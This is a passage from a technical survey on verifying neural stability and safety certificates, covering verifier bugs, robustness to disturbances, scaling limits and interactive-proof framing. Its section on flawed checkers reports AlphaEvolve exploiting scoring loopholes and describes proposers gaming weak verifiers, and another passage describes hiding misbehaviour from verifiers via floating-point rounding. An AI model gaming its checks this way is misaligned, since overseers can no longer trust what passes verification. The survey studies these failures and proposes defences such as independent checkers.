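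Both repairs need the smallest eigenvalue of Q to be above zero by some margin. If z contains an unnecessary monomial, that eigenvalue may have to be zero. In the running example, adding x₂ to z = (x₁, x₂²) forces a row of zeros into Q, because minus the Lie derivative has no x₂² term. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero, and rounding can make it negative. Removing unneeded monomials with the Newton polytope therefore makes the proof more robust as well as faster.

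*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming*, a related 2019 paper, lists two other options. One is to run the semidefinite program in unlimited precision, which works only for small problems. The other is to pass the finished function to an exact solver such as Z3. Chang and colleagues ran a similar check with dReal on the sum-of-squares functions in their comparison, and only the one for the pendulum passed.

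### Bugs in network verifiers

A verifier based on a correct theorem can still contain a programming error. Such errors are hard to notice because people usually expose a false "verified" by finding a counterexample, and on hard problems they may not find one. In an annual competition for network verifiers, the tool Marabou reported in 2023 that it had verified every instance of one benchmark. The organisers later traced these results to problems with an external solver.

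*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on problems with known answers. The researchers trained small classification networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen input near the edge of each test region and right answers elsewhere. They kept only cases where strong gradient searches failed to find the planted input. This left 206 false claims, spread over 26 networks, that a sound verifier must never accept.

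| Verifier | False claims accepted | Networks affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits | Average pooling | A wrong assumption in shared bounding software |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits | Average pooling | The same |
| Marabou (2023) | 29 | Tanh and transformer | Unknown |
| Marabou (2024) | 0 | None | |
| PyRAT | 0 | None | |

The error behind the first two rows was in auto_LiRPA, the package that computes α,β-CROWN's linear bounds, including those for Lyapunov functions. It computed bounds as if neighbouring pooling windows never overlapped, and when they did, it gave wrong bounds without warning. The developers have fixed this error.

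In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, none of the verifiers accepted a false claim about a fully connected network, the usual type for Lyapunov and barrier functions. But the benchmark tested only classification. A Lyapunov check also needs bounds on the gradient of V and on the system's dynamics, and errors in the code that computes these bounds could go unnoticed in the benchmark.

New tools can be much less reliable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 437 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool SobolBox. The organisers eventually want to require every "verified" result to come with a proof that a separate program can check. Some verifiers already produce such proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that the method is tied to one verifier. Until more verifiers produce them, running two unrelated checkers, such as dReal and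 α,β-CROWN, is a precaution that takes little extra work for small candidates.

### Checking the proof in a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if a small core program confirms every step. This removes the need to trust a large solver, whose "unsat" usually comes without a proof anyone can inspect. Cao and colleagues used Lean only for the inequalities that SMT solvers had not proved, so most of their inequalities still depend on those solvers. For sums of squares, Roux and Érik Martin-Dorel built a similar numerical check into the proof assistant Coq.

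If the inequalities are the wrong ones, proving them doesn't establish that the system is safe or stable. Lean could confirm all three printed conditions for B = x³ from the first section, even though the system in that example reaches the unsafe set. To rule this out, the proof assistant also has to derive safety or stability from the inequalities. Yong Kiam Tan and André Platzer have done this for stability in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover whose logic deals directly with differential equations.

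### From the equations to the machine

Even a flawless proof is about equations, and these only approximate the machine. To extend a proof to the real machine, one can treat everything the equations leave out as a disturbance d:

dx/dt = f(x) + d.

The checker proves that V decreases under the model f, but the real system may follow f + d, where d is the model's error. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) point out in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* that V then changes at the rate ∇V·f + ∇V·d. If ‖d‖ never exceeds D, the second term is at most ‖∇V‖·D, so V is certain to fall wherever the proven rate of decrease is greater than ‖∇V‖·D. Near the equilibrium the proven rate goes to zero, so a constant error always dominates there.

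The faster V decreases, the closer to the equilibrium the proof still works. In the running example with V = x₁² + x₂², the Lie derivative is at most −x₁² − x₂⁴, and the gradient has length 2r at distance r from the origin. With an error of at most D = 0.001, V falls whenever r³ is above 0.002, so the state ends up within about 0.126 of the origin. The state can in fact settle almost that far away. If the true second equation is dx₂/dt = −x₂³ + 0.001, the system comes to rest at (0.01, 0.1), and its distance from the origin is about a hundred times the size of the error.

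The barrier certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 for the same system is far less sensitive. On the circle B = 0, the Lie derivative is at most −0.75 and the gradient has length 2, so the safety proof still holds under any disturbance smaller than 0.375.

Wei and colleagues add a penalty on the size of ∇V to the training loss, so that disturbances have less effect. The loss also penalizes any decrease in V smaller than a fixed minimum. Without this term, training could reduce the gradient penalty by scaling V down, which would not help because the decrease would shrink by the same factor. They could run dReal only in a simplified setting, because their full networks had too many parameters.

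In discrete time, α,β-CROWN can treat the disturbance w as an extra input and check every combination of state and disturbance. Li and colleagues require

V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(now) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds ν. If V(now) is at most ρ, then V(next) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the set V ≤ 1 thus remains invariant for disturbances up to ν = 0.1, provided that the next state also stays in the checked box. The price is a check in more dimensions.

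A digital controller updates its input only at intervals, while a continuous-time proof assumes continuous updating. For example, V = x² proves that dx/dt = u is stable when u = −30x. But if the controller updates u only every 0.1 seconds, x becomes −2x after each interval, and the system diverges. Wu and colleagues found that methods designed for continuous time did poorly on discrete-time systems, and argue for proving stability in discrete time from the start.

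The controller also computes with rounded numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about its output on a real computer. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. An attacker can use such a sum as a switch that makes the network behave well in exact arithmetic and badly on the target hardware. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed networks of this kind. V never runs on the machine, so this problem affects only the controller. In an honestly trained controller, rounding errors are normally tiny and can be treated as part of the disturbance. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, as a way to make proofs about the deployed network possible.

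All these arguments depend on a bound on the disturbance, which has to come from outside the proof. Hu and colleagues derive one from recorded motion by assuming that the true dynamics are a weighted sum of known functions and estimating the weights. Given a limit on the measurement errors, only certain weights are consistent with the data, and a single inequality proves that V decreases for all of them. If the list of functions lacks a term that the real machine has, such as a form of friction, the proof may not cover the true system.

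## At what size do the methods stop working?

A sound, bug-free checker given the right equations can still run for days without an answer. Its running time grows with the number of state variables, the size of the networks, how sharply the dynamics vary, and how narrowly the inequality holds. The number of state variables usually matters most, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with it.

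### Counting boxes

Cutting each axis into 16 intervals gives 256 boxes in two dimensions, 16.8 million in six and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ in twelve. Branch-and-bound splits a box only when the bounds on it are inconclusive, so it can need far fewer boxes.

For the system dx/dt = −x in n dimensions, interval arithmetic can prove with 2n + 1 boxes that V = x₁² + … + xₙ² decreases along trajectories, which is 25 boxes in twelve dimensions. The domain is the box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, excluding states where V < 0.01. The Lie derivative is −2V, and interval arithmetic proves it negative on any box where one coordinate stays away from zero, so the slabs x₁ ≥ h and x₁ ≤ −h need no further splitting. Cutting the remainder the same way along x₂, x₃ and the other coordinates leaves a small box around the origin. If h is small enough, V < 0.01 throughout that box, so it is excluded.

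Few real systems are this easy. When the terms mix several variables, the error of the bounds depends on every side of the box. For linear bounds, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the box's width. If the margin in the inequality falls to a quarter, the boxes have to be half as wide, and in n dimensions there can be 2ⁿ times as many of them, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. Stiff dynamics, in which some variables change much faster than others, can also require smaller boxes, because the error grows with the fast variables while the margin may depend on a slow one.

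Network size mainly affects how long each box takes to check. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights and the time for one pass of linear bounds, whatever the dimension. The bounds on a larger network also tend to be looser, so it may need more boxes.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used α,β-CROWN to verify a two-variable pendulum in 33 seconds, with a three-layer network for V and a four-layer controller. Verifying a six-variable quadrotor took 1.1 hours, about 120 times as long, even though V was a quadratic and the controller had only two layers of eight neurons.

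The training method of Shi and colleagues later cut that check to 49 seconds, starting from 29 million boxes. Dividing each of the six axes into 17 or 18 parts gives about that many. A twelve-variable system divided equally finely would need the square of that number, and the check would take about 45 years even if each box took no longer.

### The largest certified systems

The largest system that Yang and colleagues certified is a quadrotor whose controller has no direct measurement of the full state. Its lidar sensor measures distances of up to five metres along six rays. A neural network called an observer uses these readings to update an estimate of the state, and the controller acts on both the estimate and the readings. The proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The quadrotor only has to hold its height, so four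 state variables are enough, and the check has eight dimensions. The check took 8.9 hours over a box of states in which the height varies by at most 0.1 metres either way.

Yang and colleagues could certify both quadrotors because they required V to decrease only inside the certified sublevel set, as in the α,β-CROWN condition described earlier. When they required V to decrease throughout the box, a gradient search kept finding violations during training.

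The older approach certifies only the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box, which leaves out more of the box as the dimension grows. Suppose each step of a system multiplies the state by 0.9, and V is the squared distance from the origin. No trajectory that starts in the box from −1 to 1 leaves it, so the new formulation can certify the whole box. The older approach can certify only the largest ball inside the box, which fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve.

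These checks are in discrete time. In continuous time, the condition multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics, and linear bounds on products are often loose. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to this case in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They derived linear bounds directly for the derivative of tanh, because combining the bounds for tanh and squaring gave bounds that were too loose.

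On six problems with two variables, α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds each, while dReal took between 114 and 39,265 seconds. α,β-CROWN was therefore 30 to 10,000 times faster (the paper puts the lower figure at 40). The wide range of dReal's times also shows how much the dynamics and the candidate matter at a fixed dimension. On a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole), which has four variables, dReal returned no result. α,β-CROWN finished in 21 hours, about 20,000 times as long as it took on the two-variable problems.

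The table gives large examples for each kind of checker, which are not necessarily records.

| Checker | System | Variables in the check | Networks in the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (PRoTECT) | Linear system, safety | 8 | None | 68 s, with the search |
| SMT (FOSSIL) | Safety benchmark | 8 | B, with linear neurons only | 52 s, with training |
| Mixed-integer (Wu and colleagues) | Cart-pole, discrete time | 4 | V and controller | 448 s |
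| α,β-CROWN (Yang and colleagues) | Quadrotor with lidar, discrete time | 8 | Controller and observer, two layers of 8 each | 8.9 h |
| α,β-CROWN (Shi and colleagues) | The same | 8 | The same sizes | 0.8 h |
| α,β-CROWN (Li and colleagues) | Cart-pole, continuous time | 4 | V and controller | 21 h |

The solvers also use different hardware, so small differences in time mean nothing. α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU, while Li and colleagues note in their tutorial that the other kinds of solver make little use of one. The certified regions vary in size too. α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds on the cart-pole model that Wu and colleagues had trained, but the certified region for such models was thousands of times smaller than the region that took 21 hours.

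Some larger results did not hold up. Wu and colleagues also reported a result for a six-variable aircraft. Their check was meant to skip only the states where every coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value, but Yang and colleagues found that the code skipped every state where any coordinate is that small. On a box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, this left out 47% of the volume instead of a millionth. The corrected code could not finish training. Dai and colleagues' mixed-integer proofs cover drones, but only for piecewise linear approximations of their dynamics.

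### Keeping the certificate simple

The eight-variable results in the table all use simple certificates. The barrier function that FOSSIL found is linear, and V for the lidar quadrotor is a quadratic with 36 coefficients. Zou and colleagues went up to ten variables with short formulas. A simple function gives the verifier fewer operations to bound and is often easier to train. This approach requires that a simple certificate exists and covers a useful region. If the linearisation at the equilibrium is stable, some quadratic is always a valid Lyapunov function near the equilibrium, but the region where it is valid may be very small.

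### Splitting a system into parts

Many large systems, such as platoons of cars, consist of small parts that affect only their neighbours. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) want to prove that such systems are string stable, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one part to the next. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, they give each part its own small certificate and limit how strongly the parts can influence each other.

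Suppose each car's deviation from its proper position follows

xᵢ(next) = 0.5xᵢ + 0.3xᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ

where xᵢ₋₁ belongs to the car in front and dᵢ is a disturbance. With Vᵢ = |xᵢ|, this gives Vᵢ(next) ≤ 0.5Vᵢ + 0.3Vᵢ₋₁ + |dᵢ|. Let M be the largest of all the Vᵢ. Then M(next) is at most 0.8M plus the largest disturbance. Without disturbances, M falls to about 1% of its starting value in 20 steps. If no disturbance exceeds 0.1, M settles at or below 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Neither figure depends on the number of cars.

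The list of functions V₁, V₂, … is called a vector Lyapunov function. In general, the bound on each Vᵢ(next) is a weighted sum of the values for part i and its neighbours, and the weights must add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin.

In a more realistic model, each car has two variables, its speed and the gap in front of it. Checking one car then involves five variables: its own two, two for the car ahead, and one disturbance. Dividing each axis into 16 intervals gives about a million boxes, or 52 million if all 50 cars are different and each needs its own check. Checking the whole platoon at once would take 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ boxes, because it has 100 state variables.

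If the influence of the car in front rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the weights add up to 1.1 and the condition fails, as it should. Each car on its own still settles, but if the first car stays one centimetre out of place, each car behind it ends up 1.2 times as far out of place as the one ahead, and the fiftieth is off by 76 metres.

The condition can also reject a system that is perfectly well behaved. Consider two parts with

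x₁(next) = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂
x₂(next) = −0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂.

Each step rotates the state and brings it 22% closer to the origin. But the weights again add up to 1.1, and rescaling V₁ and V₂ cannot bring both sums below 1. Taking absolute values discards the minus sign that makes the system stable.

Zhou and colleagues train the certificates and the weights together, and rescale the weights so that their sums always satisfy the condition. Parts with the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbours share one certificate. Platoons of 10 and 50 vehicles each took about 1,100 seconds to train and verify, because the method reduces both to the same small problem. Training and verifying every vehicle separately in the 50-vehicle platoon exceeded the four-hour limit.

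Zhou and colleagues allow vehicles to differ in parameters that enter the dynamics linearly, provided that each Vᵢ is convex. They then need to check only the extreme combinations of parameters.

They also use learned models of the dynamics and subtract a margin δ from the right side of the inequality to cover the models' error. As printed, this condition cannot hold at the equilibrium. Without a disturbance, every V is zero there, so the right side is −δ, but the left side cannot be negative. A check with this margin can therefore prove convergence only to a small set around the equilibrium.

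### Monotone systems

A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic often behaves this way, since more cars on one stretch of road now mean at least as many on every stretch later. In a monotone system, every state in a box moves to a state between those reached from the box's lowest and highest corners, so evaluating the system at those two corners replaces all the bounding and splitting.

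For example, let xᵢ(next) = 0.5xᵢ + 0.4xᵢ₋₁, where the first variable has no 0.4 term. Every variable starts between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if any variable reaches 2. If every variable is 1.5, the first becomes 0.75 and the others become 1.35. If every variable is 0, they all stay at 0. Because both coefficients are positive, any state with all variables between 0 and 1.5 moves to a state between these two results. No trajectory can therefore leave that range, which proves safety for any number of variables.

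*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* combines this idea with neural barrier certificates that are also monotone. The method certified a network of 13,659 oscillators, laid out like a power grid, in 787 seconds using 13,666 simulator runs. It requires the unsafe set to be upper-closed, meaning that an unsafe state stays unsafe when any of its variables increases. Limits on traffic density or drug concentration have this form, but an obstacle in a robot's path usually does not.

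If the number of boxes does not grow with the dimension, as the method assumes, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the dimension. Low dimension does not guarantee an easy problem, since one traffic example with two variables needed 103,000 boxes. The method can reduce the number of boxes by testing many time steps together, and it used 50,000 steps for a road with 1,000 sections.

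The paper argues that requiring monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone system that tracks upper and lower limits separately. But these limits can follow the true state poorly. In the rotating system above, the gap between them grows by 10% at each step, although the true state moves closer to the origin.

### Training in more dimensions

Proposing a candidate also gets harder as the dimension grows. For the cart-pole, the region of attraction that Li and colleagues eventually found fills less than 1% of the training box. Almost all random samples miss it, so they give little guidance on how to enlarge it.

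Their answer uses a result by Vladimir Zubov. A Zubov function W is a Lyapunov function scaled to reach 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. It satisfies

∇W·f = −Ψ(x)(1 − W)

for some function Ψ that is positive away from the origin. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, the function W = x² qualifies. Its Lie derivative is −2x²(1 − x²), and it reaches 1 at x = ±1, where the region ends.

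The first stage of training draws one batch of samples from the current estimate of the region and another from states where the network's output is close to 1. The training box starts small and grows to contain simulated trajectories that converge. For the cart-pole, it grew from ±0.4 in each coordinate to between ±3.6 and ±13.2. The second stage removes counterexamples that a gradient search finds.

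Both stages and the sampling rule were necessary. With random samples, or without the first stage, no run on the cart-pole or the six-variable quadrotor passed any test, including simulation. With only the first stage, all simulated trajectories converged, but the gradient search still found violations. On the cart-pole, the full method produced a region with 330 times the volume of the best earlier one in the comparison, and α,β-CROWN verified it.

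### Where sampling replaces the proof

At six variables, Li and colleagues could no longer prove convergence. For the quadrotor, they proved only that trajectories starting where V ≤ 0.2 stay there. This required checking only the thin shell where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, but it still took 58 hours. The evidence of convergence for this and two other six-variable systems is that simulated trajectories converged and a gradient search found no violations. The largest improvement in the paper, a region about 150,000 times larger for the quadrotor, rests on these tests.

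For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with twelve variables, over a million simulated trajectories all converged. If a million random starts all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than three in a million would fail. That is good evidence about the controller, but it does not show that V is a Lyapunov function, and any rare failures could all lie in one part of the region.

*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) relies on sampling for both of its systems. The paper studies machines with measurable parameters that change over time, such as a rocket that gets lighter as it burns fuel. Both V and the controller depend on those parameters. The two systems are a pendulum with two state variables and a motor of varying strength, and a quadrotor with six state variables and three varying outside forces. In each case, a million simulated trajectories starting in the estimated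 region converged, all under a single pattern of parameter changes.

A gradient search also found that about 1% of a million states violated the decrease condition by more than 0.001, so a sound checker would have to reject both certificates. V may still decrease at those states, because the condition requires a minimum rate of decrease, and V might meet a lower minimum everywhere.

A proof needs V to decrease at every pair of state x and parameters θ where V(x, θ) ≤ ρ, and α,β-CROWN can check this as "V decreases or V(x, θ) > ρ". Niloy and colleagues explain that existing verifiers cannot directly restrict a check to states where V(x, θ) ≤ ρ for every θ. That restriction would not be enough for a proof, because a trajectory can leave that set as the parameters change, even while V at the current parameters keeps falling. The rate at which the parameters change enters linearly, so only its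 extreme values need checking. The pendulum then needs a check in three dimensions, which looks feasible. The quadrotor needs nine dimensions, one more than the largest check in the table.

### Does the proposer or the checker fail first?

The times that Li and colleagues report allow a direct comparison.

| System (variables) | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, small torque limit (2) | 0.4 h | 4 s |
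| Cart-pole (4) | 2.1 h | 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 4.9 h | 58 h, for the thin shell only |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions (12) | 1.3 h, first stage only | None |

From two variables to four, training time rose about fivefold and verification time about 20,000-fold. At six variables, the candidates passed the gradient search, but the verifier could not complete the proof. In this range, verification fails before training does. Li and colleagues attribute this to loose bounds on the products in the Lie derivative.

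The proposer also fails at twelve variables. After long training against counterexamples, a longer search with more starting points still often found new ones, so these candidates were wrong and faster verification would not have helped. The certificates of Niloy and colleagues failed in the same way with as few as two state variables, but their training stopped once violations fell below 1%, and more training might have removed the rest.

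The two failures are also hard to separate, because the checker's time depends on the candidate. Shi and colleagues made the lidar quadrotor's check 11 times faster by training on the verifier's bounds. A cleaner test of the checker would use large systems with certificates already known to be correct. Backward generation can produce such systems, but Alfarano and colleagues used it only for systems of up to five equations.

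## What does this show about untrusted provers and sound verifiers?

Theoretical computer scientists call the pairing of an untrusted proposer with a sound checker an interactive proof. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and no prover, however dishonest, should be able to make the verifier accept a false claim. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to trained models. Its definitions help distinguish the features that certificate synthesis shares with other interactive proofs from those specific to it.

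### Self-proving models

Suppose each input x has one correct output. A verifier receives x and a proposed output y, exchanges messages with a prover, and then accepts or rejects. Amit and colleagues require two properties:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that always convinces the verifier of the correct output, for every x.
- **Soundness:** if y is wrong, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above s, even with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code.

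The number s is the soundness error. Both properties hold for every input, and neither depends on the trained model. A model's verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts when x is drawn from a given distribution and the model supplies both the answer and the proof. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. Such a model is correct with probability at least β − s, because wrong answers add at most s to the acceptance rate.

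Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and a proof is the pair (3, −2), because 3·30 − 2·42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides 3·30 − 2·42, so none can be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so s = 0.

A small transformer trained only on answers was correct for 99.8% of test pairs. When the training examples included proofs, it was correct for 98.8% of pairs but proved its answer for only 60.3%. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the examples raised the proved share to 96.0%.

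### Certificates as proofs

Certificate synthesis fits these definitions closely.

| Self-proving model | Certificate synthesis |
|---|---|
| Input | The system, the region, and any starting and unsafe sets |
| Output | The claim that the system is stable or safe |
| Proof | V or B |
| Verifier | The checker |
| Soundness error | Zero, if the checker is sound |
| Verifiability | The share of systems for which the checker accepts the proposer's function |

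Training the proposer changes only the last row, which also depends on where the systems come from. Alfarano and colleagues' transformers reached 99% on systems from their own polynomial generator but only about 12% on random ones. Methods that train a new network for each system have no distribution of systems to measure success over, and the closest equivalent is their success rate over random starts.

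When the soundness error s is zero, a transformer can submit any number of candidates without raising the chance that a false claim is accepted. If s were 1%, a proposer with 50 independent attempts at a false claim would get at least one accepted about 40% of the time.

Amit and colleagues assume that a person has proved the verifier sound. For certificates, Cao and colleagues divide this proof into two layers. The first shows that the inequalities imply stability or safety, and the second shows that the candidate satisfies the inequalities. They proved the first layer in Lean for all four kinds of problem in their benchmark. This layer needs a proof too, because B = x³ satisfies one set of barrier conditions even though the system reaches the unsafe set.

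An accepted V proves a property of one system, not of the model that proposed it. Other proofs concern the model as a whole. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) cites work from 2020 on proving that a learned model is probably approximately correct over a distribution of inputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) covers statistical claims about a model, which its owner can prove just by evaluating it on enough inputs. Neither kind of result would show whether a particular robot is stable.

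### One message and an expensive check

Interactive proofs can take many rounds, in which the verifier sends the prover random questions that it cannot predict. With enough rounds, a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *iSMC* (2026) uses such a protocol to certify the results of a model checker, a program that analyses systems with finitely many states.

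The certificate V is a single message from the prover to the verifier. Counterexamples only help the prover find a better V. The final check doesn't use them, so anyone can repeat it later with different software. A record of an interactive proof is less convincing to outsiders, because a prover who knew the questions in advance could have prepared false answers. The divisor experiment also uses a single message, so it resembles certificate synthesis more than it resembles the general theory.

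The time verification takes fits the theory less well. Amit and colleagues require the verifier to run in polynomial time and to be more efficient than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the prover's work itself. For the cart-pole in the previous section, training took 2 hours and verification took 21. Using a separate prover still makes sense there, because the verifier has no method for finding V, however long it runs.

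A longer proof can make the check faster. For a polynomial system, the proposer could send V together with Gram matrices whose entries are exact fractions. The checker would then only need to multiply out the polynomials and test whether the matrices are positive semidefinite, which takes polynomial time. For a neural V, the proposer could send the full list of boxes with their bounds, but that list can grow exponentially with the dimension.

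### Proving instability

A rejected V or a timeout is no evidence that the system is unstable. The same limitation applies to the semidefinite programs in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021). If one of these programs has a solution, the system is stable, and larger programs are more likely to yield a proof. But the paper shows that no algorithm can decide stability in general, even for a linear system with a ReLU network as its controller.

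A proof of instability needs a different certificate. *Chetaev function* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes one that consists of a function v and a region G with the equilibrium on its boundary. In G, v must be positive and increase along the motion, and it must be zero on the part of G's boundary near the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts in G close to the equilibrium cannot leave through that part of the boundary, because v is positive and rising. It cannot stay close to the equilibrium, because v would grow without limit there. So it moves away, however close it started.

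Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science give the example dx/dt = y, dy/dt = x − x³ with v = xy. The Lie derivative is x² + y² − x⁴, which is positive for |x| < 1 except at the origin. G can be the part of the quadrant x > 0, y > 0 near the origin. The spiralling system used earlier to show the danger of an excluded ball has an even simpler proof that the origin is unstable. Its function r² decreases outside the ball but increases for r between 0 and 0.1, so r² is itself a Chetaev function.

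For any sound checker, there are homogeneous systems that are not asymptotically stable but have no certificate of this that the checker accepts. If a homogeneous system is asymptotically stable, a search through ratios of polynomials eventually finds a Lyapunov function. If every other homogeneous system had a certificate that the checker could confirm in finite time, running a search for that certificate alongside the first search would always determine whether a system is asymptotically stable. Shevchenko and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this.

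Safety violations are usually easier to demonstrate, because a single trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe state is enough if the simulation has guaranteed error bounds.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

The answers that a sound checker accepts are safe training data, because none of them is false. Amit and colleagues use this in a method they call reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model writes an answer and a proof, and training makes that output more likely only if the verifier accepts it. On average, the update follows the gradient of the verifiability:

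∇ver = E[A·∇log p]

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to its own output, and A is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no derivative of the verifier, so the method would also work with an SMT solver. The model must already succeed sometimes, since rejected outputs contribute nothing. On the divisor problem, the method raised the share of answers the model proved from less than half to nearly 80%, but this took four million training steps. Developers now widely use a version of the method to train large language models.

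A verdict alone gives a proposer little help in fixing a failed attempt. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, a language model tried to repair 26 failed Lean proofs. It repaired one when told only that an attempt had failed, 17 when given Lean's error messages, and 21 when given a structured summary of the errors and the remaining goal. Counterexamples provide similar help in the search for V, and certified training goes further by using the checker's bounds directly.

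Correct training data can still be unrepresentative, because the accepted answers come from problems that the model can already solve and the checker can confirm. When Alfarano and colleagues used expert iteration, adding too many of these answers lowered accuracy on another test.

### What happens if the checker is flawed?

Optimisation can turn a rare error in a checker into a frequent one. In the running example, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂², dx₂/dt = −x₂³, with V = x₁² + cx₂² on the box |x₁| ≤ 0.4, |x₂| ≤ 1, V is a valid certificate only if c is greater than 0.25. A checker that tests only a grid of states spaced 0.2 apart would accept V once c exceeds about 0.2469, the threshold at the most demanding grid point, (0.2, 0.6). If c is chosen at random between 0 and 1, it falls in the gap between 0.2469 and 0.25 only 0.3% of the time. But a smaller c gives a larger certified region, so a proposer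 trained to enlarge that region will lower c as far as it can while the checker still accepts V, which puts c in the gap every time.

This has happened with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring. In one example, the verifier checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points instead of everywhere, which is the same flaw as in the grid above. In another, the scoring relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

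The evidence from certificate research is less direct. Wu and colleagues' code for a six-variable aircraft could no longer finish training once it checked the states it had wrongly skipped, so its earlier success may have depended on the error. Cao and colleagues re-examined 19 certificates that earlier tools had accepted under their own conditions. Some of those conditions left out a neighbourhood of the origin or allowed δ-sat answers. Under strict conditions, only 11 certificates passed, while four returned δ-sat and four failed a sum-of-squares recheck. A δ-sat answer or a failed recheck doesn't prove a certificate false, but these results suggest that proposers often satisfy only the conditions their own checker tests.

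One protection is to keep the final checker out of training. According to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), Yang and colleagues do this by training against a gradient search instead. A candidate that exploits a weakness of the gradient search then fails the final check, which wastes time but does not produce a false proof.

Certified training removes this separation because it trains on the bounds the final verifier will use. If a bug made some of those bounds too optimistic, training could steer V towards the states where the bug occurs. There seems to be no published test of whether this happens with neural certificates. A second check by unrelated software not used in training would guard against it.

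### Guarantees from samples alone

A sound checker needs the system's equations. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, do without them and use only recorded trajectories. They draw N starting states at random, record the motion for a fixed number of steps, and train a network V on the results. Their guarantee has the form

P[risk(V) ≤ ε(C, q, N)] ≥ 1 − q.

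The risk is the probability that a new random trajectory violates the certificate's conditions. The outer probability is over the choice of the N samples, so q is the chance of drawing a misleading set. C is the size of a "compression set", a subset of the samples from which training would have produced exactly the same V. The bound ε is smaller when C is smaller, because a V that depends on few samples is less likely to be overfitted to them.

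One can also bound the probability that a trajectory becomes unsafe without a certificate, by counting how many random trajectories do. If none of N trajectories becomes unsafe, the bound ε solves (1 − ε)ᴺ = q. With N = 1,000 and q = 0.00001, ε is 1.1%. The table shows both bounds for three safety problems with the same N and q.

| System | Bound with certificate | Time | Bound without certificate | Time |
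|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 4.4% | 7,490 s | 1.1% | 6 s |
| Eight variables | 1.9% | 0.3 s | 1.1% | 2.3 s |
| Two variables, some trajectories unsafe | 38.7% | 32,360 s | 3.8% | 4.4 s |

In the last case, about 1.3% of new trajectories were in fact unsafe. The bounds do not depend directly on the dimension, and the method can handle a system that is only mostly safe, for which no ordinary barrier certificate exists. But for someone who only wants the probability of failure, counting gives a tighter bound, and it took far less time in both two-variable problems. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is useful in itself and could later help in designing controllers.

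These guarantees are much weaker than a proof. They cover only a limited number of steps, and only starting states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Even then, they allow some trajectories to fail. The failures could all come from one small set of starting states, and an opponent who can choose the starting state could pick one of them.

The guarantee also depends on how the proposer works, because the theorem applies only to training algorithms with certain properties. If V came from an unknown source that had already seen the samples, those samples would provide no guarantee. Testing V on fresh trajectories would provide one, though it would still be statistical. Rickard and colleagues enforce the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets only at a dense set of points. Those conditions do not involve the dynamics, so an ordinary checker could prove them without the equations.

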